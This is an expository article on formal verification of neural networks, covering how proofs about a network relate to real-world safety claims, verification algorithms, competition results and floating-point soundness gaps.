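# When mathematical guarantees about neural networks justify real-world safety claims

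## What is proved about a network and what is claimed about the world

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves. A typical result is that an image classifier gives the label "stop sign" to one photograph of a stop sign and to every copy in which no pixel differs by more than a set amount. Engineers who build cars, aircraft systems or medical devices want to use such results as evidence that people will not come to harm when the network is in use. But the proof is about a function on lists of numbers, and a safety claim about streets, runways or patients needs premises that the proof cannot supply. Guaranteed safe AI, a proposal to put mathematical guarantees on advanced AI systems, involves the same step from proof to safety.

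### Networks, properties and verifiers

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and the output a score for each possible label. The network computes its output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its incoming numbers by parameters called weights, adds parameters called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Engineers train the network by adjusting the weights and biases until its outputs fit a large set of examples. After training, the parameters stay fixed. A classifier is a network whose output picks one label from a list, usually the one with the highest score.

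Kwiatkowska and Zhang, in *When to Trust AI*, use an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two outputs, y₁ and y₂. With σ for ReLU, the layers are:

z₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂)

z₃ = σ(z₁ + 3z₂), z₄ = σ(−z₁ + 2z₂)

y₁ = z₃, y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄

The input (1, 0) gives z₁ = z₂ = 1, then z₃ = 4 and z₄ = 1, and so the outputs 4 and −9. Suppose we want to prove that y₁ is at least as large as y₂ for every input whose two numbers both lie between −1 and 1. We can't do this by testing inputs one at a time, because there are infinitely many, but a short argument is enough. ReLU never returns a negative number, so z₃ and z₄ are zero or more, which makes y₁ zero or more and y₂ zero or less. Real networks are far too large to reason about by hand like this, so people use verification algorithms instead.

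From here on, a property consists of a set X of inputs and a condition Y on outputs. A network f has the property if f(x) satisfies Y for every input x in X. Researchers most often study local robustness, where X contains every input within a given distance of one chosen input and Y requires the label to stay correct. Other properties refer to what the input numbers stand for. The oldest benchmark in the field, ACAS Xu, concerns a network that turns five measurements of another aircraft's position and speed into one of five pieces of advice, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict". *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites one of the nine properties that the system's engineers wrote for the network: if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the output is not "clear of conflict".

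A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute a property of a network. In practice it searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates Y. If none exists, the property holds. Testers also look for counterexamples, but each test covers only one input. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives this as the reason for wanting proofs in cars and avionics.

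A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it can prove every true property given enough time. An incomplete verifier sometimes answers "unknown", which is a nuisance because the engineer learns nothing. Unsoundness is worse because the engineer may then hold a certificate (the checked result that a property holds) for a false property.

### From the machine to the world

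Researchers in this field often call any statement of the form "if x is in X, then f(x) satisfies Y" a safety property, and *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) follows that usage. Kwiatkowska and Zhang likewise informally call a network's decision safe when it satisfies a given property. Under this usage, "y₁ is at least y₂" is a safety property even if violating it would harm no one.

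Safety engineers use the word differently. They start from hazards, which are states of a system and its surroundings that can lead to harm, such as a car approaching a pedestrian with too little road left to stop. A requirement is what people want to be true in the world, such as that the car does not hit anyone.

In the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave developed a scheme for connecting software requirements to programs. Its best-known statement is their article "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). Zave writes in *Foundations of Requirements Engineering* that the environment is "the only thing" that matters where requirements are concerned. Jackson's *The meaning of requirements* (1997) explains the idea with a lift. Passengers want the lift to come when they press the button. The computer can read buttons and floor sensors and switch a motor on and off, but how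 the car then moves depends on physical facts about the building. The sensor at a floor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor goes off. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor.

The scheme has three parts:

- W, the assumptions about the world, which are supposed to be true whatever the machine does.
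- S, the specification, which sets out what the machine must do, purely in terms of the signals that pass between it and the world.
- R, the requirement.

The engineer has to show that W and S together entail R, written W, S ⊢ R. This means that R must follow logically from W and S alone, without any further knowledge of the world. (Jackson writes E for the assumptions instead of W, and other authors write D.) Carnegie Mellon University teaches the same scheme for systems with learned components, where the incoming signals are camera and lidar data and the outgoing signals are engine and brake commands.

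Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, apply it to automatic braking. Their system has a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images and an ordinary program that brakes when the network reports one. With invented round figures, the three parts might look like this:

- R: the car does not hit a pedestrian who steps into its lane.
- S: when the camera delivers an image that belongs to a set P, the system sends the full-brake signal within half a second and holds it until the car stands still.
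- W: the car travels at 14 metres per second or less, about 50 kilometres per hour. Pedestrians step into the lane at least 25 metres ahead and do not walk towards the car. From that moment the camera delivers images that belong to P. On the signal, the brakes take at least 7 metres per second off the car's speed every second.

In half a second the car covers at most 7 metres. Braking from 14 metres per second then takes 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres. The total is 21 metres and the pedestrian is at least 25 metres away, so R follows. If ice on the road limits braking to 1.4 metres per second per second, braking takes 70 metres and the car hits the pedestrian, even though the machine still meets S.

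Something like this may have happened to an Airbus A320 that landed in Warsaw on a rainy day. In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde suggests that the braking logic relied on the assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. That assumption is false when a plane aquaplanes, because it moves without its wheels turning.

A proof about a network seldom establishes S, let alone R. It establishes a property of one component. The difference between the property that was proved and the requirement it stands for is the specification gap. To close it, engineers have to show that the property and the rest of the software together yield S, and that S and a true W entail R. The gap can be very wide. A network that outputs "weak left" for every input whatever has the ACAS Xu property quoted above, because "weak left" is not "clear of conflict". It would be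 useless for avoiding collisions. (The other eight properties exist for good reason.)

Part of the gap comes from the words used. Every term in W, S and R needs a rule for recognising what it stands for, and the rule will have hard cases because the physical world has no sharp boundaries. Jackson concludes that a claim to meet the requirement can be no more accurate than this link between terms and things. The link can also be wrong. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve.

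In the braking example, P is the troublesome term because W is plausible only if P contains the images that pedestrians actually produce, and nobody has exactly defined that set. Burton, Hodge and colleagues (2025) studied a lane-centring function with a learned lane detector. They list the systematic specification of traceable safety requirements for learned components among the most significant challenges in assuring such systems.

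### The argument in five premises

The reasoning that leads from a proof about a network to a claim about safety has five premises:

1. The mathematical network has the property: for every input in X, its output satisfies Y.
2. The running network has it too, because on X the computation in the machine satisfies Y wherever the mathematical network does.
3. The inputs met in use lie in X.
4. The proved output condition is the right one for those inputs. An output that satisfies Y is correct for the scene that produced the input.
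5. Given such an output, and assumptions about the rest of the system that are true, the hazard does not arise.

If all five premises hold, the conclusion follows. The running network satisfies Y on every input it receives, so its outputs are correct, and correct outputs keep the system out of the hazard. A verifier checks the first premise and can help establish the second if it models the machine's arithmetic. The other three depend on facts about streets, sensors and brakes.

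The argument needs all five premises. Suppose the property of the pedestrian detector is local robustness around each photograph in a large collection, meaning that every image close to a photograph gets the label a human annotator gave it. In each of the following cases, one premise is false, the other four are true, and the car fails to stop.

The verifier is unsound. It reports the property as proved, but the network labels one image close to a photograph of a child in a grey coat "no pedestrian". The car's computer gives the same outputs as the network, including this wrong label.

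A verifier can correctly prove a property of a network that uses exact real numbers, but a car's computer rounds those numbers. If the score for "pedestrian" leads by less than the rounding error on some image, the computer can output a different label. *TorchLean* (2026) describes the general problem that engineers can prove a property of one object and deploy another, since the same network may exist as training code, an exported file and a compiled program.

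Even if the proof and the program are both correct, the camera may deliver an image that is not close to any photograph in the collection. Bennaceur and colleagues trained a detector on a general collection of photographs and ran it in a driving simulator. In clear conditions it consistently failed to detect children with enough confidence to trigger the brakes, while its detection of adults was comparatively stable. In moderate fog it missed every child and sometimes detected adults late. Extra training on 1,000 labelled examples of child pedestrians cut collisions in the previously failing clear-weather scenarios from 100% to none. The experiments were small, with five runs per type of pedestrian in fog, so they don't give a failure rate for real roads. They also involved no proofs, but they show how an ordinary street scene can fall outside the set of inputs that the designers had in mind.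 A better set is hard to write down because, according to Cordeiro and colleagues, the inputs that a network will meet in operation have no precise mathematical definition in most cases, and the usual substitute is a small region around each training example.

A wrong label also defeats the argument. The collection includes a photograph of a person crouching beside a bin. The annotator saw only the bin and labelled the photograph "no pedestrian". The network has the property, so it gives that wrong answer for every image close to the photograph, including one that the camera later captures.

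A car can also fail to stop in time when its detector is right, because the road is icy or, in principle, because its computer is slow. A more accurate detector can even make the braking system worse. When Bennaceur and colleagues replaced their detector with a larger one, its standard accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but its processing time per image rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds, and the car braked late at short distances. They blame the added delay. That seems too small to be the full explanation, since a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds, and something else in the simulation probably contributed.

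If a premise is false, the proof is no longer a reason to expect the car to brake, though the car may well brake anyway.

Mathematicians can also prove much of the fifth premise if they have a model of the physical system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) first proves that the network has a certain property, then proves that any function with that property keeps the modelled system safe. Its running example is a car that steers against a crosswind. The network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's position, and its output u changes the car's velocity. The property is that whenever both readings lie between −3.25 and 3.25, the quantity u + 2 × (current reading) − (previous reading) lies strictly between −1.25 and 1.25. The second proof uses this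 property to show that the modelled car never leaves the road, however long it drives. Because the property covers only readings between −3.25 and 3.25, the second proof must also show that the readings stay in that range, which establishes the third premise within the model.

The theorem requires that the wind shift by no more than 1 per unit of time and that the sensor never be off by more than 0.25. If the wind shifts faster than this, it could blow the car off the road even though both proofs are correct.

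## How properties of neural networks are proved

The first premise of the argument is that the mathematical network satisfies Y for every input in X. Verifiers establish it by reasoning about all of X at once, and most of their methods grew out of work on local robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define that property for an input x, its correct label y and a number ε:

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, the network gives x′ the label y.

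This is a perturbation bound with radius ε. The bars stand for the distance between x′ and x, which researchers measure in several ways. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any single number, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. If two pixels change by 0.3 and 0.4 and the rest don't change, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.4, the ℓ2 distance is 0.5, and the ℓ1 distance is 0.7.

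### Intervals and straight lines

Take a network with two inputs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.1

Suppose a positive y means "pedestrian". The input (1.0, 0.2) gives h₁ = 0.8, h₂ = 1.2 and y = 0.5. We want to prove that y stays positive when each input value changes by up to 0.1 in either direction.

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation, which replaces every number in the calculation with a range:

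- x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3.
- x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.6 and 1.0. All of these are positive, so h₁ has the same range.
- x₁ + x₂ lies between 1.0 and 1.4, and so does h₂.
- y lies between 2 × 0.6 − 1.4 + 0.1 = −0.1 and 2 × 1.0 − 1.0 + 0.1 = 1.1.

These bounds are correct but too loose to determine the sign of y. The lower bound combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 0.9, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 1.1, even though no single input can meet both requirements.

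We can avoid this by keeping the expressions and putting in numbers only at the end. Both sums are positive throughout the region, so y = 2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.1, which simplifies to x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1. Its smallest value is 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.1 and its largest is 1.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. So y is always positive, and the property holds.

This worked because neither ReLU ever received a negative number. If the number z going into a ReLU can have either sign, the neuron is "unstable", and no single linear expression equals its output. Linear relaxation encloses the output between two straight lines instead. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

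αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. The verifier carries both lines through the remaining layers. Since every α gives a correct bound, it can try many values and keep whichever gives the tightest result.

Bounding each ReLU with lines loses some precision. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's small network from the previous section has z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and y₁ = z₁ + 3z₂, with both inputs between −1 and 1. The largest possible y₁ is 6, at the input (1, −1). Both ReLU inputs range from −2 to 2, so intervals give z₁ ≤ 2 and z₂ ≤ 2, and therefore y₁ ≤ 8. With relaxation, the upper line for each ReLU is half its input plus 1. Substituting these lines into y₁ gives y₁ ≤ 2x₁ − x₂ + 4, which is at most 7. If an engineer needs to know that y₁ never exceeds 6.5, both methods return "unknown", even though the true maximum is 6.

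### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound deals with this by dividing the inputs into cases. For the same network, we can split them by the sign of x₁ + x₂. Where the sum is zero or less, z₁ is 0, and relaxing only z₂ gives y₁ ≤ 1.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 3, which is at most 6. Where the sum is positive, z₁ equals x₁ + x₂, and the bound becomes 2.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3, which is also at most 6. The two cases cover every input, so y₁ never exceeds 6.5.

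If a case remains undecided, the verifier splits it again. Once it has fixed the sign at every unstable neuron, the network is linear within each case, and linear programming can decide whether the property holds there. This makes branch and bound complete for ReLU networks. Some verifiers split the input region instead of the neurons.

Exact solvers start from the other end. They encode the whole network as constraints, add the negation of the property, and search for numbers that satisfy everything, which would be a counterexample. For an unstable ReLU with input z and output a, Kwiatkowska and Zhang give an encoding with an extra variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

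a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ uδ, a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

Setting δ = 0 forces a to be 0, and setting δ = 1 forces a to equal z. A general-purpose mixed-integer solver can then do the search. Reluplex, an early specialised solver, lets its candidate solution temporarily break some of the ReLU constraints and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only when repeated repairs fail.

With n unstable neurons there can be 2ⁿ cases, so these methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but finding one is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause in a list, such as "a or not b or c", is true.

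The translation represents true as 1 and false as 0. ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 if the clause above fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of one such term per clause, so it reaches 1 only when all clauses hold. Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so the second output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all variables x. Each of these terms is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 solves the 3-SAT problem. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verifiers, uses networks of this kind as a test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that half of the 100 formulas have a solution and half do not, so the right answers are known in advance.

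A verifier that handled every ReLU network in polynomial time would therefore prove that P equals NP, which is an open question. NP-completeness does not show that verification must take exponential time. It also concerns the worst case, and a trained network may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a logic puzzle.

### Lipschitz bounds

Another approach is to bound how fast the output can change anywhere. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the output by more than L × d. In the pedestrian example, the first layer stretches ℓ2 distances by at most √2, ReLU never stretches them, and the last layer stretches them by at most √5. The product, √10, is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. Since y = 0.5 at the input (1.0, 0.2), y stays positive at every input less than 0.5 / √10 ≈ 0.158 away from it.

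Once L is known, each new certificate takes one run of the network and one division. But in a deep network, the product of the layers' constants can be far larger than the true rate of change, which makes the radii small. Designers therefore train networks to have small constants. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lipschitz methods can be ten times faster than randomized smoothing, but support fewer network designs and often certify smaller radii.

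They also allow a global guarantee that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label, unless the classifier abstains on one of them. The exception is necessary because, without abstention, regions with different labels would share a boundary, and inputs on opposite sides of it could be arbitrarily close.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing ignores the inside of the network and only needs to run it. It turns any classifier f into a new classifier g, as follows:

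1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to every number in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run f on each copy.
3. Return the label that comes up most often.

Let pA be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most likely label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that g gives the same label to every input within ℓ2 distance

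r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For instance, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is about 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The theorem works because a small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. For any f, a change of length d can lower pA from 0.9 to no less than Φ(1.28 − d/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This lower bound is about 0.75 at d = 0.3, still a clear majority, and reaches one half at d = 0.64.

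Nobody knows pA exactly for a real network, so the certificate is based on a sample. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 noisy copies get the label "dog". Then, with 99.9% confidence, pA is at least 0.89, so pB is at most 0.11. The radius shrinks slightly, to 0.61. On average, up to one such certificate in a thousand may be wrong.

The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, so an engineer who certifies g but installs the original network f because it is faster has no guarantee. The difference in speed is large. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that certifying one small image with ordinary smoothing and 10,000 noisy copies took about 14 seconds on a powerful graphics card.

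Most classifiers also do badly on noisy images, which makes pA low and the radius small or zero. A common remedy is to put a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of the classifier. The theorem still holds because the two networks together can be treated as a single classifier f. But the denoiser estimates the noise imperfectly, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) found that its outputs differ more from the original images as σ grows. The paper's method trains the classifier on the denoising errors that most impair its predictions.

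A larger σ allows larger certified radii but lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Sun and colleagues report that a classifier with σ = 0.25 labels 86.6% of test images correctly and certifies 57.0% at radius 0.5, but none at radius 1.0. It certifies none because of the sample size. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the confidence bound on pA is only about 0.9993, which caps the radius at 0.25 × 3.2 = 0.8. With σ = 1.0, the classifier certifies 19.3% of images at radius 1.0 but labels only 48.0% correctly. Sun and colleagues' own method uses a second smoothed network to set σ for each image, so certification also requires proving that σ stays the same throughout the certified region.

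### Certified accuracy

Researchers compare methods by certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and whose label the method certifies at a given radius. The table gives strong recent results. The ℓ∞ figures come from Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The ℓ2 figures, reported by Sun and colleagues, are for an earlier smoothing method with a fixed σ. These ℓ2 figures are probably not records, since Hedayatnia and colleagues claim a further improvement on both sets of images. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 means that every colour value in the image can change by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

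| Images | Radius | Accuracy without perturbation | Certified accuracy | Guarantee | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | proof | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | proof | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | proof | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 86.61% | 57.02% | 99.9% confidence | Sun and colleagues |
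| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 1.0 | 73.49% | 28.58% | 99.9% confidence | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 99.9% confidence | Sun and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% | 99.9% confidence | Sun and colleagues |

ImageNet consists of full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version with 200. Only smoothing has a row for the full ImageNet, where its classifier has 305 million parameters and its denoiser has 552 million.

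These are not high numbers for a safety argument. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 classifier has no certificate for almost two thirds of the test images, and training it to be certifiable has considerably reduced its ordinary accuracy. Some of the missing certificates may be due to the verifier rather than the network. In the same experiments, a wider CIFAR-10 network had a certified accuracy of 60.28% at 2/255, but the verifier ran out of time on another 14.33% of the images, so the true share of robust images could be anywhere between 60% and 75%.

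Much higher figures exist for ℓ1 distance. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 3.0, compared with 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested against. The method replaces the network near each input with a linear approximation. Without a bound on the approximation's error, the figure applies to the approximation and not to the network, so it warrants caution.

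### What the competition shows about verifiers

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. The organisers run all the verifiers on machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets none for "unknown", and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

In 2025, seven verifiers competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of related problems, and it counted as regular if at least half the teams voted for it. The smallest networks, which encode 3-SAT problems, had about 100 parameters. The largest, the image classifier VGG-16, had 138 million. The 2026 competition had 13 verifiers, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics cards, won both years. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems,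 including all 18 on VGG-16. Vibecheck, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak made in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

The parameter counts make verification look more scalable than it is. In some of the VGG-16 problems only a single pixel may change. On small image transformers with at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN solved 123 of 200 problems. It solved 38 of 60 on networks like those in the table above, from which the benchmark's author had deliberately picked many slow cases. Branch and bound matters a great deal on hard problems: SuperSimple, a baseline verifier that uses relaxation without it, proved none of the 200 problems on the CIFAR-100 image set, and α,β-CROWN proved 127. (The benchmark's authors had already removed the problems that basic relaxation could prove.)

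Wrong answers cast more doubt on the first premise. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues counted 55 from SobolBox, 5 from NeuralSAT and 2 from CORA. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its author describes its proofs as unsound. When the organisers relaxed their test for counterexamples by one part in a million, to allow for rounding errors, five verifiers had wrong answers and SobolBox's count rose to 437. In 2026, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer. Agate had 955, and its author blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 and α,β-CROWN had one. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not every wrong answer was a false proof.

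They could also be too low. For most problems nobody knows the right answer, so a verifier loses points for a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. In 2026 a verifier called ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 of the image transformer problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. ACT may have an unusually good method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be wrong. We can't tell which from the scores, because the benchmark excludes most of the images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues had warned a year earlier that this benchmark might fail to expose unsound verifiers.

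The organisers eventually want to require a written proof with every "proved" result, so that a separate program could check it. Until then, an engineer who needs the first premise to hold would be wise to run two verifiers from different teams.

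## Whether the network that runs is the network that was verified

The implementation gap is the difference between the mathematical network and the computation that runs on the machine. A second verifier from a different team may catch a bug in the first, but most verifiers reason about exact real numbers, so agreement between them doesn't establish the second premise, that the running network has the property too.

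Some differences between the verified network and the one that runs arise before any arithmetic takes place. Verifiers usually read networks from a common file format called ONNX, and Cordeiro and colleagues describe conversion to it as a largely manual and unverified procedure. An ONNX file also omits details that affect the result, such as the order in which the machine adds numbers. These details depend on the software that runs the network. It may merge two layers into one for speed, or use one of several algorithms for the same layer, and on graphics cards the algorithm can change from run to run.

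### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store real numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision, the default in most machine learning software, keeps 24 digits and takes up 32 bits, while double precision keeps 53 and takes up 64. After each operation, the machine rounds the result to a number it can store.

In double precision, the next number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. The machine can't store 2⁵³ + 1, so it rounds it to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, it therefore gets

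2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

Precision matters too: 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double.

A single neuron may add up hundreds of products, and a graphics card splits such sums among many processors. The resulting rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can still make a property false. Some networks replace the S-shaped functions called sigmoids with SoftSign, x / (1 + |x|), which takes less computation. In exact arithmetic, a larger x never gives a smaller output. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that in single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.9374999. A proof that SoftSign never decreases would therefore be correct for exact arithmetic, but the program would still violate the property.

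### Errors in the verifier and errors in the network

Verifiers also run on computers, so their own calculations contain rounding errors, which can lead them to report a false property as proved. This undermines the first premise. Rounding in the running network undermines the second, and more careful arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help if it still analyzes the mathematical network.

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler et al., 2025) presents a program that issues Lipschitz certificates using exact fractions, along with a proof that the program is correct. Its certificates are true of the mathematical network, but some are false of the network that runs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports inputs that the program certifies even though the running network gives a different label to another input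 within the certified radius.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) names the two standards. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the mathematical network, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce. The paper proves that interval methods can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

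The sums above show why. To stay theoretically sound, interval arithmetic rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. If the verifier computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right, no step needs rounding and its interval contains only 1. A machine that computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ outputs 0, which lies outside that interval. If the verifier had used the machine's order, its interval would have run from 0 to 2, which contains both answers.

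Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic gives correct bounds for a machine that always adds numbers in one known order, provided the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They also prove that if the machine may use any order, then for some order and input the verifier's interval misses a possible output. The verifier could avoid this by finding the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result. They suspect that finding these orders is NP-hard. Verifiers based on linear relaxation have the same weakness, because for a plain sum of constants they do the same calculation as interval arithmetic.

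### Networks that change with the machine

Szász and colleagues then tested real verifiers. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard set of small images, and made five altered versions, each designed to behave normally in some computing environments and give wrong labels in others. One version labelled 98.11% of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. Another, running on a graphics card with the PyTorch library, scored 0.11% when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing ten at a time.

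Eight verifiers were each given four of these tests, one on precision and three on the order of addition. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of the images. All eight passed the easiest test on order, but four verifiers failed all three remaining tests and the other four failed two. β-CROWN, a method used in the competition winner α,β-CROWN, was among those that failed three.

The hardest test on the order of operations, which every verifier failed, should carry somewhat less weight because its network never misbehaved in any of the eight environments tested. The verifiers were wrong only about an order that some machine might use. The precision test is harder to dismiss. All the verifiers can run in double precision, and an engineer who verifies a network that way and then runs it in single precision, PyTorch's default, creates the mismatch that the test exploits.

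### What happens with ordinary networks

Nobody would produce such networks by accident. They are a serious concern for an engineer who gets a network from an outside supplier, but they provide little evidence of how often rounding invalidates a certificate when nobody is trying to deceive the verifier.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found false certificates for networks they trained in a standard way to resist perturbations. They took 32 images from MNIST and 32 from CIFAR-10 and dimmed each one until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, only just certified it. Then they searched the certified region for an image that the running network labelled differently. They tried this with five implementations of the network's convolution layers and found such an image in 82 of the 320 cases. On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded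 for 25 of the 32 images with an implementation that trades accuracy for speed, and for 6 with the most reliable one.

Images this close to the edge always exist, unless the network gives every input the same label or no image can be certified. As we gradually change a certified image into one with a different label, the original label's smallest lead anywhere in the region around the image changes continuously from positive to negative. Along the way, it must take positive values smaller than any rounding error. A complete verifier certifies every image for which this lead is positive, including these.

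The loose bounds of incomplete verifiers leave some slack. CROWN, which uses linear relaxation, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. Murray's experiments suggest that the slack is usually enough to prevent false certificates. They used three ordinary networks in single precision, for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). At the radii normally used for these networks, between 0.141 and 0.3 in ℓ2 distance, a search through the test images found no false certificates. A different search that could also adjust the starting image did find some, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002.

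Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors much larger. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, but the search now found false certificates at the normal radii for 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images. The true counts may be higher, because the search can miss some. The certifier can't distinguish an altered network from an ordinary one because it doesn't check for rounding errors.

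*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* translated a selection of the competition's problems into C and re-ran the counterexamples that verifiers had found. For 206 of 208 false properties, at least one counterexample still violated the property. For the other two none did, so rounding can also remove a violation that exists in the mathematical network.

If engineers trained a small network themselves and run it in single precision, rounding is unlikely to cause an accident. Rounding matters mainly where two labels are almost tied, and there even the mathematical network is close to changing its answer. This judgement is based on experiments and may not hold at lower precision. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii at which Murray found false certificates rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

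### Allowing for rounding

A tempting remedy is to verify a slightly larger region than necessary, for example a radius of 0.1 when the engineer needs only 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody knows how much larger is large enough without a bound on the rounding error. Murray derives such a bound for networks made of fully connected layers with functions such as ReLU. The new certifier accepts an input x only if, for every competing label,

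m > Lε + E₁ + E₂.

Here m is the running network's lead at x, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the lead in the mathematical network. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε of x. Switching from the running network to the mathematical one at x changes the lead by at most E₁. Moving to another input within ε of x then changes it by at most Lε, and switching back to the running network there changes it by at most E₂. If m is greater than E₁ + Lε + E₂, the label can't change.

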